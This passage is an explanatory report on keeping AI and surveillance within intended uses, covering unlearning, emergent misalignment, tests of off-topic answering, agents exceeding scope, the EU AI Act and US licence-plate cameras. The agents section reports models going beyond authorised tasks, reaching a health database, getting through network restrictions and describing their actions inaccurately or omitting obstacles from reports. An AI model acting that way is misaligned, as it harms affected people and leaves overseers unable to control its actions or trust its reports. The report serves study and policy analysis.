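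This method is very successful by the usual measures. In most of the tests, performance fell by more than 80% on the targeted skill and by less than 10% on other skills and general knowledge. But the model's weights are unchanged, so no maths has been removed from it, and the program works more like a filter.

Li and colleagues tried to remove skills from models by pruning neurons. They could remove maths and keep programming, but when they tried to remove programming and keep maths, the models produced nonsense after losing only 0.01% of their neurons. The two skills probably share neurons.

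Barez and colleagues think skills are harder to remove than facts because a skill can arise from combining harmless pieces of knowledge. Removing knowledge can also make a model less safe. For instance, a model without knowledge of security flaws may fail to detect them in the code it writes.

Unlearning also can't separate purposes that rely on the same skill. Li and colleagues note that their method needs a set of examples that captures the skill to be removed. Finding missing children in video and following protesters both depend on recognising people, so a police force that wanted a model to do only the first would have no such set and would need a use restriction.

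### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning a model on one task can change how it behaves on many others. Jan Betley and colleagues came across this by accident in 2025, when language models they had fine-tuned on insecure computer code also began to behave badly in conversations unrelated to programming. This effect is known as emergent misalignment. Betley's team suggested that the models had learned a "malicious persona" from the code, but *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) calls that explanation vague.

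Researchers already knew that fine-tuning could make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats emergent misalignment as a separate problem, because the harmful behaviour spreads far beyond the subject of the training data. Other teams have found emergent misalignment in models of different families and sizes. It can occur even when fine-tuning trains only a tiny add-on to the original weights.

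Researchers can't easily say how common the bad behaviour is, because the measured rate can change substantially if a different judge scores the same answers or if they move the threshold for counting an answer as misaligned. The usual score also doesn't separate a malicious model from one that has become worse at answering. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* deals with this by comparing each fine-tuned model with the original and with a model fine-tuned on similar but harmless data.

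Later work has made the idea of a persona more precise. Researchers record a model's internal activity after telling it to be evil and again after telling it to be kind, and the difference gives them a direction they can measure. Fine-tuning on a narrow task can move the model in the evil direction generally, which would explain why its behaviour changes on unrelated questions. Another proposed explanation is that a model learns to behave badly in general more easily than it learns to behave badly on only one task.

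Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that fine-tuning harms a model's answers to some questions much more than others. They could partly predict which questions from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. They also varied the training schedule to try to make the model learn the narrow task equally well but behave better elsewhere, with no clear success. Researchers still disagree about what causes emergent misalignment.

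The code in Betley's experiment was insecure, so the result doesn't suggest that fine-tuning a model on good translations would make it malicious. But a developer who isn't sure the training data is clean should test the model on tasks far from its intended job.

### Assistants that should stay on topic

Most companies that want a narrow assistant rely on a system prompt. *OFFTOPICEVAL* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works by writing prompts for 21 assistants, including one for a bank and one for scheduling medical appointments. Each prompt described the assistant's role, listed what it could and couldn't do, and gave examples of proper refusals.

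The researchers then asked each assistant 50 questions it should answer and 3,351 it should decline. The questions it should decline were factual ones from MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. The researchers also had another model reword these questions to look like part of the assistant's job while still asking for the same information.

The overall score is the harmonic mean, 2AR/(A + R), of the share of proper questions an assistant accepts, A, and its average refusal rate for the plain and disguised off-topic questions, R. The score is low if either number is low, so an assistant that refuses everything scores zero. Llama 3.3, for example, accepted 99.6% of proper questions but refused only 37% of off-topic ones on average, which gives it a score of 54.

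The researchers tested six families of models whose weights anyone can download. The percentages below are for the larger model in each family, on questions in English.

| Family and larger model | Proper questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised questions refused | Score | Score of smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (24B) | 73% | 100% | 76% | 80 | 50 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99% | 99% | 29% | 78 | 65 |
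| GPT-OSS (120B) | 99% | 80% | 36% | 73 | 63 |
| Phi-4 (15B) | 95% | 84% | 28% | 70 | 49 |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 74% | 94% | 18% | 64 | 40 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 100% | 70% | 4% | 54 | 24 |

The 12 models refused an average of about 70% of plain questions and 26% of disguised ones. Mistral has the best score partly because it refuses so many questions, including a quarter of those it should answer.

Answering one off-topic question can also make a model more likely to answer others. When Lei and colleagues set up Llama 3.3 as a human resources assistant, it refused almost every plain off-topic question at first, but only 53% of them after it had answered a disguised one.

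The best closed models, which companies offer only as a service, did much better. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored about 97, and GPT-5 scored 89. Smaller closed models were less reliable, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused only 8% of the plain off-topic questions. Even a high score doesn't guarantee that an assistant will stay on topic. The researchers could still get leading models to answer a programming question outside their job by disguising it further.

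Lei and colleagues tried two remedies, each a short instruction placed after the user's message. The first, to go back to the system prompt before answering, raised Llama 3.3's score from 54 to 95 and the 30B version of Qwen-3's from 65 to 92. But Gemma-3 fell from 64 to 51, because it began to refuse most of the questions it was supposed to answer. The second, to reduce the user's question to its simplest form and then respond, raised Llama 3.3's score only to 77. GPT-5 rose to about 92 with either remedy. A company would have to test the remedies on its own model and in each language its customers use. In Hindi, the instruction to return to the system prompt made Mistral refuse about four-fifths of the questions it should have answered.

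A bank's assistant does the bank little harm by answering a question about history, but Lei and colleagues argue that the answer still shows a loss of control. They also argue that a model that can't recognise an obviously off-topic question isn't fit to follow complicated rules. That may be too strict, since a model might answer harmless off-topic questions and still refuse dangerous ones.

The models in this test date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones do well on a related test of AI agents in companies. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) gives GPT-6 Astra safety scores of at least 0.989 on all three of its levels, while the weakest model's score falls to 0.522 on the third. It measures something different from Lei and colleagues' test, so it doesn't show whether disguised questions are still a problem.

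### Agents that exceed their task

An agent can break a limit through its actions as well as its words, and it may harm people who never used it. *SABER* (2026), a test of programming agents, judges them by their actions and the state in which they leave a project. It concludes that besides refusing bad requests, agents have to plan safely and use no more access than a job requires.

*ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment when the only way to reach the goal is to break them. An agent that succeeds must have broken the rules, but one that fails may have broken them too, so researchers can't measure obedience by counting failures. Models with almost the same ability differed significantly in how well they kept to their limits, which suggests developers can improve one without giving up the other. Violation rates in this test are probably higher than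 in ordinary work, where an agent often has a permitted way to finish.

Agents have also exceeded their limits outside such tests. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model were involved in a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when its task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time.

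The improvement did not carry over to the next version. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user, and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

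The same model had become better at finishing difficult work. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains that OpenAI had reduced what it calls "model laziness", in which a model stops before the job is done. Jain said it was hard to get an agent to push through obstacles and still respect its limits. An agent has to tell whether a blocked website is a fault to work around or a restriction to obey.

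Two other incidents added to the pressure on OpenAI. Rai reports that an experimental model accessed an Australian health system's database. According to Digital Trends, another agent got through a gap in the company's network restrictions, and OpenAI paused training and running its most capable models with tools.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since resumed training, but with the models cut off from the internet. That limit doesn't depend on the model's willingness to obey. In November the company released GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). But it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, so a user who wants to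 know how it got past them may have to check the logs.

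## The EU AI Act: rules tied to a system's intended purpose

Developers can't easily make a model that recognises missing children but not protesters, because both tasks use the same skill, but a law can allow one use and forbid the other. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) does this by tying most of its duties to what a system is for. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* contrasts the Act's binding rules with the guidelines and recommendations that regulators around the world have mostly issued.

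The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, postponing many duties and adding two bans. A marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows the amended text.

### Who decides what a system is for

Under the Act, a provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. A deployer is whoever uses the system professionally. If a police force buys face-recognition software, the seller is usually the provider and the force is the deployer.

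The Act defines a system's intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of use. The provider's instructions, technical documents, advertisements and sales statements all help establish that purpose. So a company that advertises its camera software to police as a way to identify protesters can't avoid the rules by describing it in the manual as a tool for counting people.

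A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product that needs an outside safety check, such as a lift. It can also be high-risk because its intended use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, policing, migration and border control, and courts and elections. The policing entries include software for judging the reliability of evidence or the risk that someone will reoffend.

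Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, test the system, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. Deployers must follow the instructions, assign trained people with the authority to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months.

A provider can claim an exemption for a system on the list if the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a "narrow procedural task" or prepares material for a human assessment. A system that profiles people never qualifies. The provider makes this judgement itself, then documents it and registers the system. The Omnibus removed the requirement to summarise the provider's reasons in the register entry, which now only has to name the condition the provider relies on. Authorities can still demand the full assessment.

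If a deployer changes a system's purpose and thereby makes it high-risk, the deployer becomes the provider under the Act. For example, a company might buy software for sorting customers' letters and use it to rank job applicants. The company would then have to do all the testing and documentation that the law requires for recruitment software. The original provider would have to give it technical documents, information about known weaknesses and access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that the system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. This exception gives sellers a good reason to write use restrictions, and a customer who ignores one may be unable to meet its new duties without the seller's help.

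Regulators may have trouble discovering that a system's purpose has changed. Providers of high-risk systems must plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse, but foreseeable misuse doesn't by itself make a system high-risk. The duty to keep logs also applies only to high-risk systems, so software sold for a harmless purpose may leave no record of how people use it.

### One face-matching program, several sets of duties

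A face-matching program measures how similar two faces are. The same program could unlock a phone, check a passport or search a crowd.

A phone with face unlock compares the face in front of it with its owner's stored face. The EU's 2024 AI Act calls this one-to-one check biometric verification, and Annex III leaves out systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be. According to the preamble, such checks are likely to have only a minor effect on people's rights compared with remote identification. The phone's maker has almost no duties under the Act beyond supporting its staff's understanding of AI, and the owner has none because the Act exempts personal use. Data-protection law applies separately.

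An automatic passport gate also makes a one-to-one comparison, between the traveller's face and the passport photograph. Annex III exempts the verification of travel documents from its entry on identifying people at borders. If the border police also compared each face with a list of wanted people, the program would be identifying people, and that use would be high-risk.

Searching a crowd means comparing many people's faces with a database, usually from a distance and without their active involvement. This is remote biometric identification, which the Act always classes as high-risk where the law permits it. Two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. However, EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities from this rule on the grounds that it is disproportionate. The exemption weakens a protection against automation bias where a false match could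 lead to an arrest.

| Use of the program | Legal treatment | Main duties under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocking a phone | Not high-risk | Almost none |
| Checking a passport photograph | Not high-risk | Almost none |
| A shop searching live video for banned customers | High-risk | Testing, documentation, oversight and logs |
| Police searching recorded video for a suspect | High-risk | The same, plus authorisation in most cases |
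| Police searching a live crowd | Prohibited, with exceptions | The same, plus a national law, authorisation and notification of each use |

The high-risk duties in this table don't apply until December 2027.

### Practices the Act forbids to the police

Several of the Act's prohibitions affect policing. Nobody may use AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Software that also considers other evidence may be high-risk but still lawful. The Act also prohibits building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or CCTV. It bans systems that infer people's race, politics, religion or sexual orientation from their bodies or faces, although police may still label and sort biometric data in some circumstances.

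The ban on inferring emotions applies only in workplaces and education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. A system that claims to read a suspect's emotions in a police interview is therefore high-risk but not prohibited.

The most detailed prohibition concerns live remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places. Police may use it only when strictly necessary for one of these aims:

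- finding particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or finding missing people;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- locating or identifying a suspect in a listed serious crime, such as murder or rape, that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

The prohibition covers the use and not the product, so a company can still sell the software.

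Suppose police want to use live identification to search for an abducted child at a railway station. Their country must first have a law that allows it for this purpose. The police must also assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system, although in an emergency they can register it afterwards. They then apply to a court or an independent authority, which must find the search necessary and proportionate and limit its duration, area and targets. In an urgent case, the police can start immediately and apply within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results.

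The police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for, and nobody may make a decision that has adverse legal effects for someone based on a match alone. The police must notify the national data-protection and market-surveillance authorities of each use. These authorities report to the European Commission every year, and the Commission publishes combined figures without sensitive operational details.

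These rules restrict whom the police can look for, but the cameras still have to scan everyone who walks past. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* notes that affected people can complain to a market-surveillance authority. That right is of little use to passers-by who don't know that a camera scanned them. Their protection therefore depends largely on how carefully the courts examine police requests.

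The Act restricts searches of recorded footage less than live searches. Police looking for a suspect or convicted person must request authorisation within 48 hours, but they don't need it to initially identify a suspect from objective facts linked to the crime. Every search must be linked to a crime, the threat of one or a missing person. Police could therefore look for someone who smashed a window at a protest, but not identify everyone who attended. The Act counts searches made after a short delay as live, to stop police from evading the stricter rules, but it doesn't specify how long the delay must be for footage to count as recorded.

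### Models without a single purpose

General-purpose models fit badly into this scheme because their developers sell them for almost any use. A law that made developers meet the duties for every possible use would treat every chatbot as both recruitment software and police software. But if the law applied to a model only after somebody chose a use for it, the companies that build products from it might lack the information they need to make those products safe.

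The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose AI models. Lawmakers added such rules during the negotiations, distinguishing a model from the systems that people build with it. A company that turns a model into a recruitment product declares a purpose and has the usual duties of a provider. The rule on changing a purpose expressly covers general-purpose systems. For example, if a police force used an ordinary chatbot to judge whether a witness's evidence was reliable, the force could become the provider of a high-risk system.

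The model's developer must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material, regardless of what its customers do. Purpose still matters, because the documentation must include the tasks the model is intended to perform and the developer's policies on acceptable use.

For the most advanced models, however, the Act's rules depend on capability. It presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the same threshold at which Aguirre would require developers to report a model. Whatever purpose they declare, developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce large-scale risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists chemical and biological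 weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control among the risks the Commission has in mind.

The Omnibus moved further away from declared purposes when it banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the law if it intends its system to make this material, or if the system lacks adequate safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatedly make it without significant modification. The preamble to the Omnibus lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output. The safeguards must match the state of the art and either prevent the system from making the material or sufficiently reduce the likelihood that it will.

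A deployer breaks this ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such images, whereas a provider can break it if its product readily makes them. The bans on crime prediction and political or racial categorisation have no such test for providers. A provider breaks those by marketing a system for the forbidden purpose, so a company that sells a general-purpose model probably isn't liable if a police force misuses it.

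### The military and national-security exclusion

The Act doesn't apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The exclusion covers private contractors as well as armies and intelligence agencies. It also applies when a system is not on the European market but its output is used in the EU exclusively for these purposes.

The preamble to the EU's 2024 AI Act gives different reasons for excluding defence and national security uses. For defence, it cites the limits the EU treaties place on the Union's role and describes public international law as the more appropriate framework for lethal force. For national security, it cites the treaty rule that this is each member state's sole responsibility, as well as the special needs of security services and the national laws that govern them.

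The main criticism is that the Act leaves out the uses in which mistakes can do the most harm. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants will have to document and test it, but the Act requires neither for software that ranks people for an army to kill. International law restricts attacks and weapons, but it doesn't give a regulator like the AI Office access to a supplier's documents. It is also little reason to exclude a security service that watches people in its own country in peacetime.

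During the negotiations over the Act, European Digital Rights, a network of civil-liberties groups, opposed a blanket exemption for national security. Critics of the exemption can cite a 2020 judgment on communications data, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that states can't escape EU law merely by invoking national security. But the case concerned duties that states had imposed on telecoms companies, which the court distinguished from what states do themselves. The judgment is therefore a better argument for regulating companies that supply security agencies than for regulating the agencies directly.

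Many dual-use products still fall under the Act because its exemption uses the word "exclusively". A company that sells a face-search system to both armies and police forces must meet the Act's requirements. An army that buys the system can still use it for military purposes without following them.

Whether the Act applies can also change when one agency borrows another's system, even if the software, cameras and database stay the same. If police borrow a military system to search for a suspect, the Act applies to that use, and the police must make sure the system complies. The Act doesn't apply when a security service borrows a police system for national security.

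Counter-terrorism makes this boundary especially hard to draw. The Act counts preventing threats to public security as law enforcement, but national-security services can also do this work. Police need authorisation under the Act to search a live crowd for a terrorist, while an intelligence agency running the same search for national security doesn't. A government could avoid the Act's safeguards by giving the job to the agency, although national law might impose its own. It is also unclear what the Act requires when the agency runs the search and passes only a name to the police. Similar problems arise whenever data collected for one purpose is used for another.

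The exclusion refers to AI systems and doesn't mention general-purpose models. A company that offers such a model to the European public therefore seems to keep its duties for the model even if an army also uses it.

### What applies in December 2026

The Act takes effect in stages, and the Omnibus changed several of the dates.

| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| Most prohibitions, including the limits on live identification by police | Since 2 February 2025 |
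| Duties for general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| Telling people that they are talking to a chatbot, and labelling deepfakes | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Bans on non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material | Since 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III | From 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | From 2 August 2028 |

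The EU had planned to apply the Annex III duties from August 2026, but postponed them because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would check compliance. The postponement also covers the rule that turns a deployer into a provider and the limits on searching recorded footage. For now, the Act restricts how police search live crowds, but only other laws, such as data-protection law, apply when they search recorded footage.

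Some systems will have even longer to comply. If a system is already on the market when the high-risk duties begin, those duties apply to it only after its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A police force could therefore buy a face-search system in 2027 and use it for more than two years before the duties applied to it.

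The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that this maximum also applies to the bans that began in December. Most other breaches carry a maximum of €15 million or 3%.

The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and can demand documents, test models and impose fines. National authorities supervise most other systems. The Omnibus put the Office in charge of most systems that a company builds on its own model, and allowed it to inspect the company's premises. National authorities still supervise systems that police authorities provide themselves.

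The Office has few people for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put its evaluation unit's staff at 36. Broadband Breakfast's *EU to Crack Down on AI Deepfakes, Illicit Imagery and Hacking* (2026), an Associated Press report, described a 38-person expansion of the Office.

Neither the Office nor any national authority appears to have fined anyone under the Act by early December 2026. The Commission has been investigating X since January over sexual images made with its Grok tool, but it opened that case under the Digital Services Act, Help Net Security reports.

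## Licence-plate cameras in US cities: how uses spread beyond the stated one

The United States has no general law like the AI Act, so states, cities and police chiefs have mostly set their own limits on police cameras. Many of them have argued in 2026 about Flock Safety, an Atlanta company whose roadside cameras read licence plates. Flock said in August that it had more than 120,000 cameras in over 6,000 communities, and Engadget's *Flock cuts over a quarter of its workforce* reports that they were scanning plates more than 20 billion times a month. Reading plates is a narrow task, but a record of where cars have been can help with almost any inquiry into a person's movements.

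### From a passing car to a search

The camera photographs each passing car, and software reads the plate and notes the make, model, colour and details such as dents or bumper stickers. According to Wikipedia, the camera sends this information over the mobile phone network to a central server, which stores it with the time and place. The server also compares each plate with police lists of stolen and wanted cars and alerts nearby officers to a match.

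An alert can be wrong because the software misread the plate or because the list contains a mistake. In *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, Flock's chief executive, Langley (2026), writes that the system discards uncertain readings before sending alerts, and that officers should check the plate by eye before acting. He puts errors at fewer than nine per million alerts, but that counts only the errors people reported. Engadget describes officers detaining a couple at gunpoint, in front of their three-year-old granddaughter, after a camera confused the letter O with a zero. CBS News' *Plymouth City Council votes to terminate contract with Flock* reports that police in Plymouth, Minnesota, made a mistaken arrest because someone in another state had entered a plate wrongly in a national database.

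Officers can also search past records by plate, to see where cameras recorded a car, or by description, such as a red pickup with a dented door. Hall (2026) reports in *Florida’s limited ban on Flock cameras only scratches the surface* that police in St. Petersburg, Florida, operate about 50 Flock cameras but can search data from more than 1,000 other agencies. Each agency chooses whom to share with, and those that join Flock's national lookup can search each other's data.

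An audit log records how many cameras each search covered and the reason the officer gave. Officers used to type the reason in their own words. Since December 2025 they have had to choose an offence from a list, according to *Update to California Agencies from Flock Safety*, a letter from the company to Californian police (Colwell).

### What the cities bought the cameras for

Police usually justify the cameras as a way to recover stolen cars, find missing people and identify suspects. In Texas, much of the money for them came from a 2023 law that added $1 to car insurance policies to combat catalytic converter theft. A state agency used that money to help pay for at least 3,200 Flock cameras, although lawmakers said they hadn't discussed such cameras before passing the law, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott blocks state agencies from spending money on Flock cameras* (2026).

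Most of the evidence that the cameras work comes from the company and the police. Langley claims that Flock helps solve more than a million crimes a year, and that in July 2026 it detected over 1,000 missing people and over 20,000 stolen cars. Plymouth's police cited two cases that year in which the cameras helped them make arrests. But police in Taylor, Texas, who had eight cameras from late 2023, found that they used the cameras far less than expected and that the cameras had not proved useful in solving crime. Fox 7 Austin's *City of Taylor terminates contract with Flock Safety* reports that the city then ended its contract.

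Flock's totals don't measure how many of those crimes the police would have solved without the cameras. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar places with and without cameras. Neither the company's figures nor the police's examples include such a comparison.

### Searches for immigration enforcement

In May 2025 the news site 404 Media revealed that local officers were running national searches for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports people, although ICE had no contract with Flock. Stanley (2025), in *I’m Hearing About More Pushback Against Flock*, argues that this shouldn't have surprised anyone, since ICE was already known in 2019 to be using a competitor's plate-reader system.

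That summer, Langley (2025) admitted in *Ensuring Local Compliance* that some of Flock's public statements about its dealings with the government had been inaccurate. Flock had no current contract with the Department of Homeland Security, but it had run limited pilots with two of the department's agencies, Customs and Border Protection and Homeland Security Investigations. Langley said one purpose of the pilots was to fight human trafficking.

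An audit in Savannah, Georgia, found that an ICE agent had used the city's licence-plate data, although the city didn't share it with ICE. His wife, a Savannah police officer, had given him her login. International Business Times' *Savannah Police Officer Fired for Giving Flock Login to ICE Agent Husband* reports that her account was used for 983 searches on 97 plates across six states. He told investigators that every name he ran was an ICE target, and she argued that all the searches were for law enforcement. The city replied that another agency's investigation didn't authorise access to its system. It fired her for breaking departmental policy, but investigators did not find that she had broken Georgia's plate-reader law, which lets police share data with federal agencies.

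Stricter state laws don't always stop data sharing. For 11 years, California has forbidden local police to share plate data with federal or out-of-state agencies. Its attorney general sued the city of El Cajon in 2025, alleging repeated violations. The city's police say the case is about how to interpret the law and has nothing to do with immigration enforcement. San Diego's police accidentally shared data when they first installed Flock cameras, according to KGTV's *Sen. Schiff questions Flock Safety over ICE access*.

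Boston tried to prevent data sharing by contract and confirmed with Flock that the sharing setting was off. Three days into the city's 2025 trial, police discovered that outside agencies could see its data, and blamed a vendor error. According to Biometric Update's *Flock’s nationwide surveillance network faces mounting scrutiny*, the city hasn't established whether anyone outside searched the data.

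### The Texas search of May 2025

The most disputed search took place on 9 May 2025 in Johnson County, Texas. A man had told the sheriff's office that his partner had taken pills to end her pregnancy two weeks earlier. A sergeant searched for her car, first in a week of data from 17,684 cameras and then in a month of data from 83,345. The reason logged both times was "had an abortion, search for female".

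The sheriff said the woman's family feared she would bleed to death and that his deputies wanted to get her to a hospital. Flock said she was a missing person who was never under criminal investigation, and called reports to the contrary misleading.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, later obtained the incident report and the lead detective's sworn affidavit. They describe a "death investigation" of a "non-viable fetus". Deputies collected photographs and the envelope the pills had arrived in, and asked the district attorney's office whether they could charge the woman. The office told them they couldn't. The affidavit doesn't mention a worried family. In a report written almost a month after the search, when the case was already national news, the sergeant said officers had told him about a large amount of blood and he had wanted to check on the woman and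 her children. The detective, who had been at the scene, did not describe finding any blood.

The woman came to the sheriff's office a week after the search to report that the same man had violently assaulted her, and he now faces charges.

EFF campaigns against plate readers, but it based its account on the sheriff's office's own records, and The Record also reported that those records undermine the sheriff's explanation. Deputies could have been worried about the woman and investigating her at the same time. Searching only to check that she was safe would be close to an ordinary use of the cameras, finding missing people, while searching for evidence about the abortion would be quite different. The search would have looked the same either way, and it included cameras in Washington and Illinois, where the law protects access to abortion.

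### How function creep works

Function creep, the spread of a system or its data to new purposes, is especially easy with plate readers because police can't predict which cars will later be reported stolen, so the cameras have to record them all. Police can then search those records for any other purpose.

Suppose a city buys 20 cameras to find stolen cars. When someone is murdered, the police check the cameras for the killer's car. The city then shares its data with the next town, because thieves drive across the boundary, and later joins a national lookup system, which gives its detectives access to thousands of cameras in return. Eventually an officer a thousand miles away uses the city's data to enforce a law that the city's state doesn't have. Each step seems small, and the council may have voted only on the original purchase.

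Police can get access to licence-plate camera data even if their city buys nothing. Chicago's police ran more than 23,000 Flock searches from May to July 2026 without a city contract, using data from private camera owners or other police departments. Fox 32 Chicago's *Chicago police accessed Flock camera data despite no city contract* (2026) notes that the lack of a contract also left the city without local rules on how officers searched or kept the data.

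The number of searches makes a new use hard to notice. Runnels (2026) reports in *DPS will continue its vast Flock camera network in Texas* that agencies around the country search the Texas state police's Flock database every four seconds on average, or about 21,600 times a day. After a newspaper asked about this access, the state police said they would limit it.

This account is mostly right that only access changes while the cameras' abilities stay the same, but software can also add abilities. Hackers obtained a Flock camera, and researchers who examined it found that its software also detected people and bicycles. Flock says that police can search for people only in images from its other types of camera, and that none of its cameras use face recognition.

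Some of the worst abuses are personal misuse rather than function creep. In September 2026, prosecutors in Indiana charged five current or former Indianapolis officers over alleged improper searches. Court records described by Biometric Update attribute over 4,400 searches to one officer, who was looking up his wife, a friend of hers and a man he thought she was dating. Nobody would defend such searches as a new purpose for the cameras, whereas an officer's whole department may approve of an immigration search that the camera's owner never agreed to.

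### What each safeguard can catch

In August 2026, Flock announced stricter safeguards, several of which become compulsory for police customers by the end of the year. The safeguards work in different ways, and all of them differ from a warrant requirement, which Flock opposes.

| Safeguard | What it can prevent | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reason | Searches for a blocked word or offence | Only what the officer chose to enter |
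| Case code | Searches with no case behind them, if someone checks the code | A code that doesn't match the search |
| Audit | Further misuse by someone the audit catches | Unusual patterns, such as constant searches for one plate |
| Short retention | Tracing a car's older movements | Nothing |
| Limits on sharing | Direct searches by excluded agencies | Nothing about searches that others run for them |
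| Warrant | Searches that a judge finds unjustified | The grounds the officer gave beforehand |

Stated reasons have been a weak check on searches. International Business Times' *Cops Searched Flock's 19,000-Camera Surveillance Network for Reasons Like 'LMAO' and 'IDK'* reports that EFF found officers had given reasons such as "LMAO" and "idk" for searches made between 2023 and late 2025. For more than 6,300 searches, officers entered only "TBD". The list of offences prevents such answers, but it can also hide useful ones. The Texas search came to light because a sergeant typed "abortion". If he had picked a standard category, outsiders would have had much less reason to ask about it.

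Requiring a case code wouldn't have stopped him either, because both his searches carried the number of a real investigation. The requirement is better at stopping officers who have no case, although they can enter the number of an unrelated one.

Flock's audit tool looks for suspicious patterns, such as one officer searching for the same plate under several case numbers, according to Techlicious. It has helped catch officers accused of stalking, but the Indianapolis officer's searches had gone on for about 20 months. A single search on behalf of ICE with a plausible reason would probably not stand out. Flock also leaves most of the checking to police departments, which are unlikely to object to a use they approve of. Senator Josh Hawley said the company had told him it "conducts very little oversight of client searches".

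Short retention is the only Flock safeguard that doesn't depend on anyone's honesty, because nobody can search deleted data. Flock has cut its recommended period from 30 days to seven, but existing customers keep their current periods, and detectives will be able to preserve particular records for longer. Langley says that over 90% of searches without a full plate happen within a week. The change therefore hinders the police little, but it also prevents few of those searches. A seven-day limit would have cut the second Texas search from a month of data to a week.

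Flock is also letting cities choose the offences for which other agencies may search their cameras. A city could allow searches for stolen cars but block immigration searches. This addresses function creep more directly than the other measures, but it relies on the officer who runs the search to select the true offence.

### New laws and cancelled contracts

Several states have now written permitted purposes for licence-plate data into law. These laws apply purpose limitation, the principle that whoever collects data for one purpose may not use it for an incompatible one. Purpose limitation governs the data even after it passes to someone else, whereas the EU AI Act ties duties to the purpose a provider gives a system.

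Washington's March 2026 law allows police to use plate readers to investigate felonies and gross misdemeanours and to find stolen vehicles and missing people. It forbids using them to enforce immigration law or to track people who seek protected health care, and it limits data retention to 21 days (American Immigration Council and IRIS, *Washington Enacts the Driver Privacy Act*). Oregon allows 30 days and requires audits. Residents there can also sue companies that sell or misuse the data, so enforcement doesn't depend only on the police (Nanguneri, 2026, *A new Oregon law regulates police use of license plate readers*). A Connecticut law that took effect in October stops police from sharing data with out-of-state agencies that use it to investigate immigration violations (Napack, *New Conn. law bars LE from sharing LPR data for immigration enforcement*).

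Texas and Florida have restricted funding and locations instead. The Texas Tribune's *Texas freezes installation of Flock cameras along state roads* (2026) reports that Governor Greg Abbott of Texas paused state funding for Flock cameras in late August, and that his transport department later stopped issuing permits for new plate readers on state roads. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, ordered his state to remove plate readers from its roads. These orders reduce the number of cameras but don't restrict what police may search for with the rest.

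Secure Justice, a group that opposes surveillance, counts around 300 local and state governments that cancelled or declined to renew contracts with Flock in 2026. When Flock didn't respond to Plymouth's cancellation for more than a week, the police chief had his staff unplug the cameras, according to Tom's Hardware's *Police Chief physically unplugs Flock cameras after the company ignores contract cancellation*. On 2 December Flock announced that it was cutting 391 of its 1,409 jobs, Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming At Crossroads Over Flock Cameras* (2026) reports.

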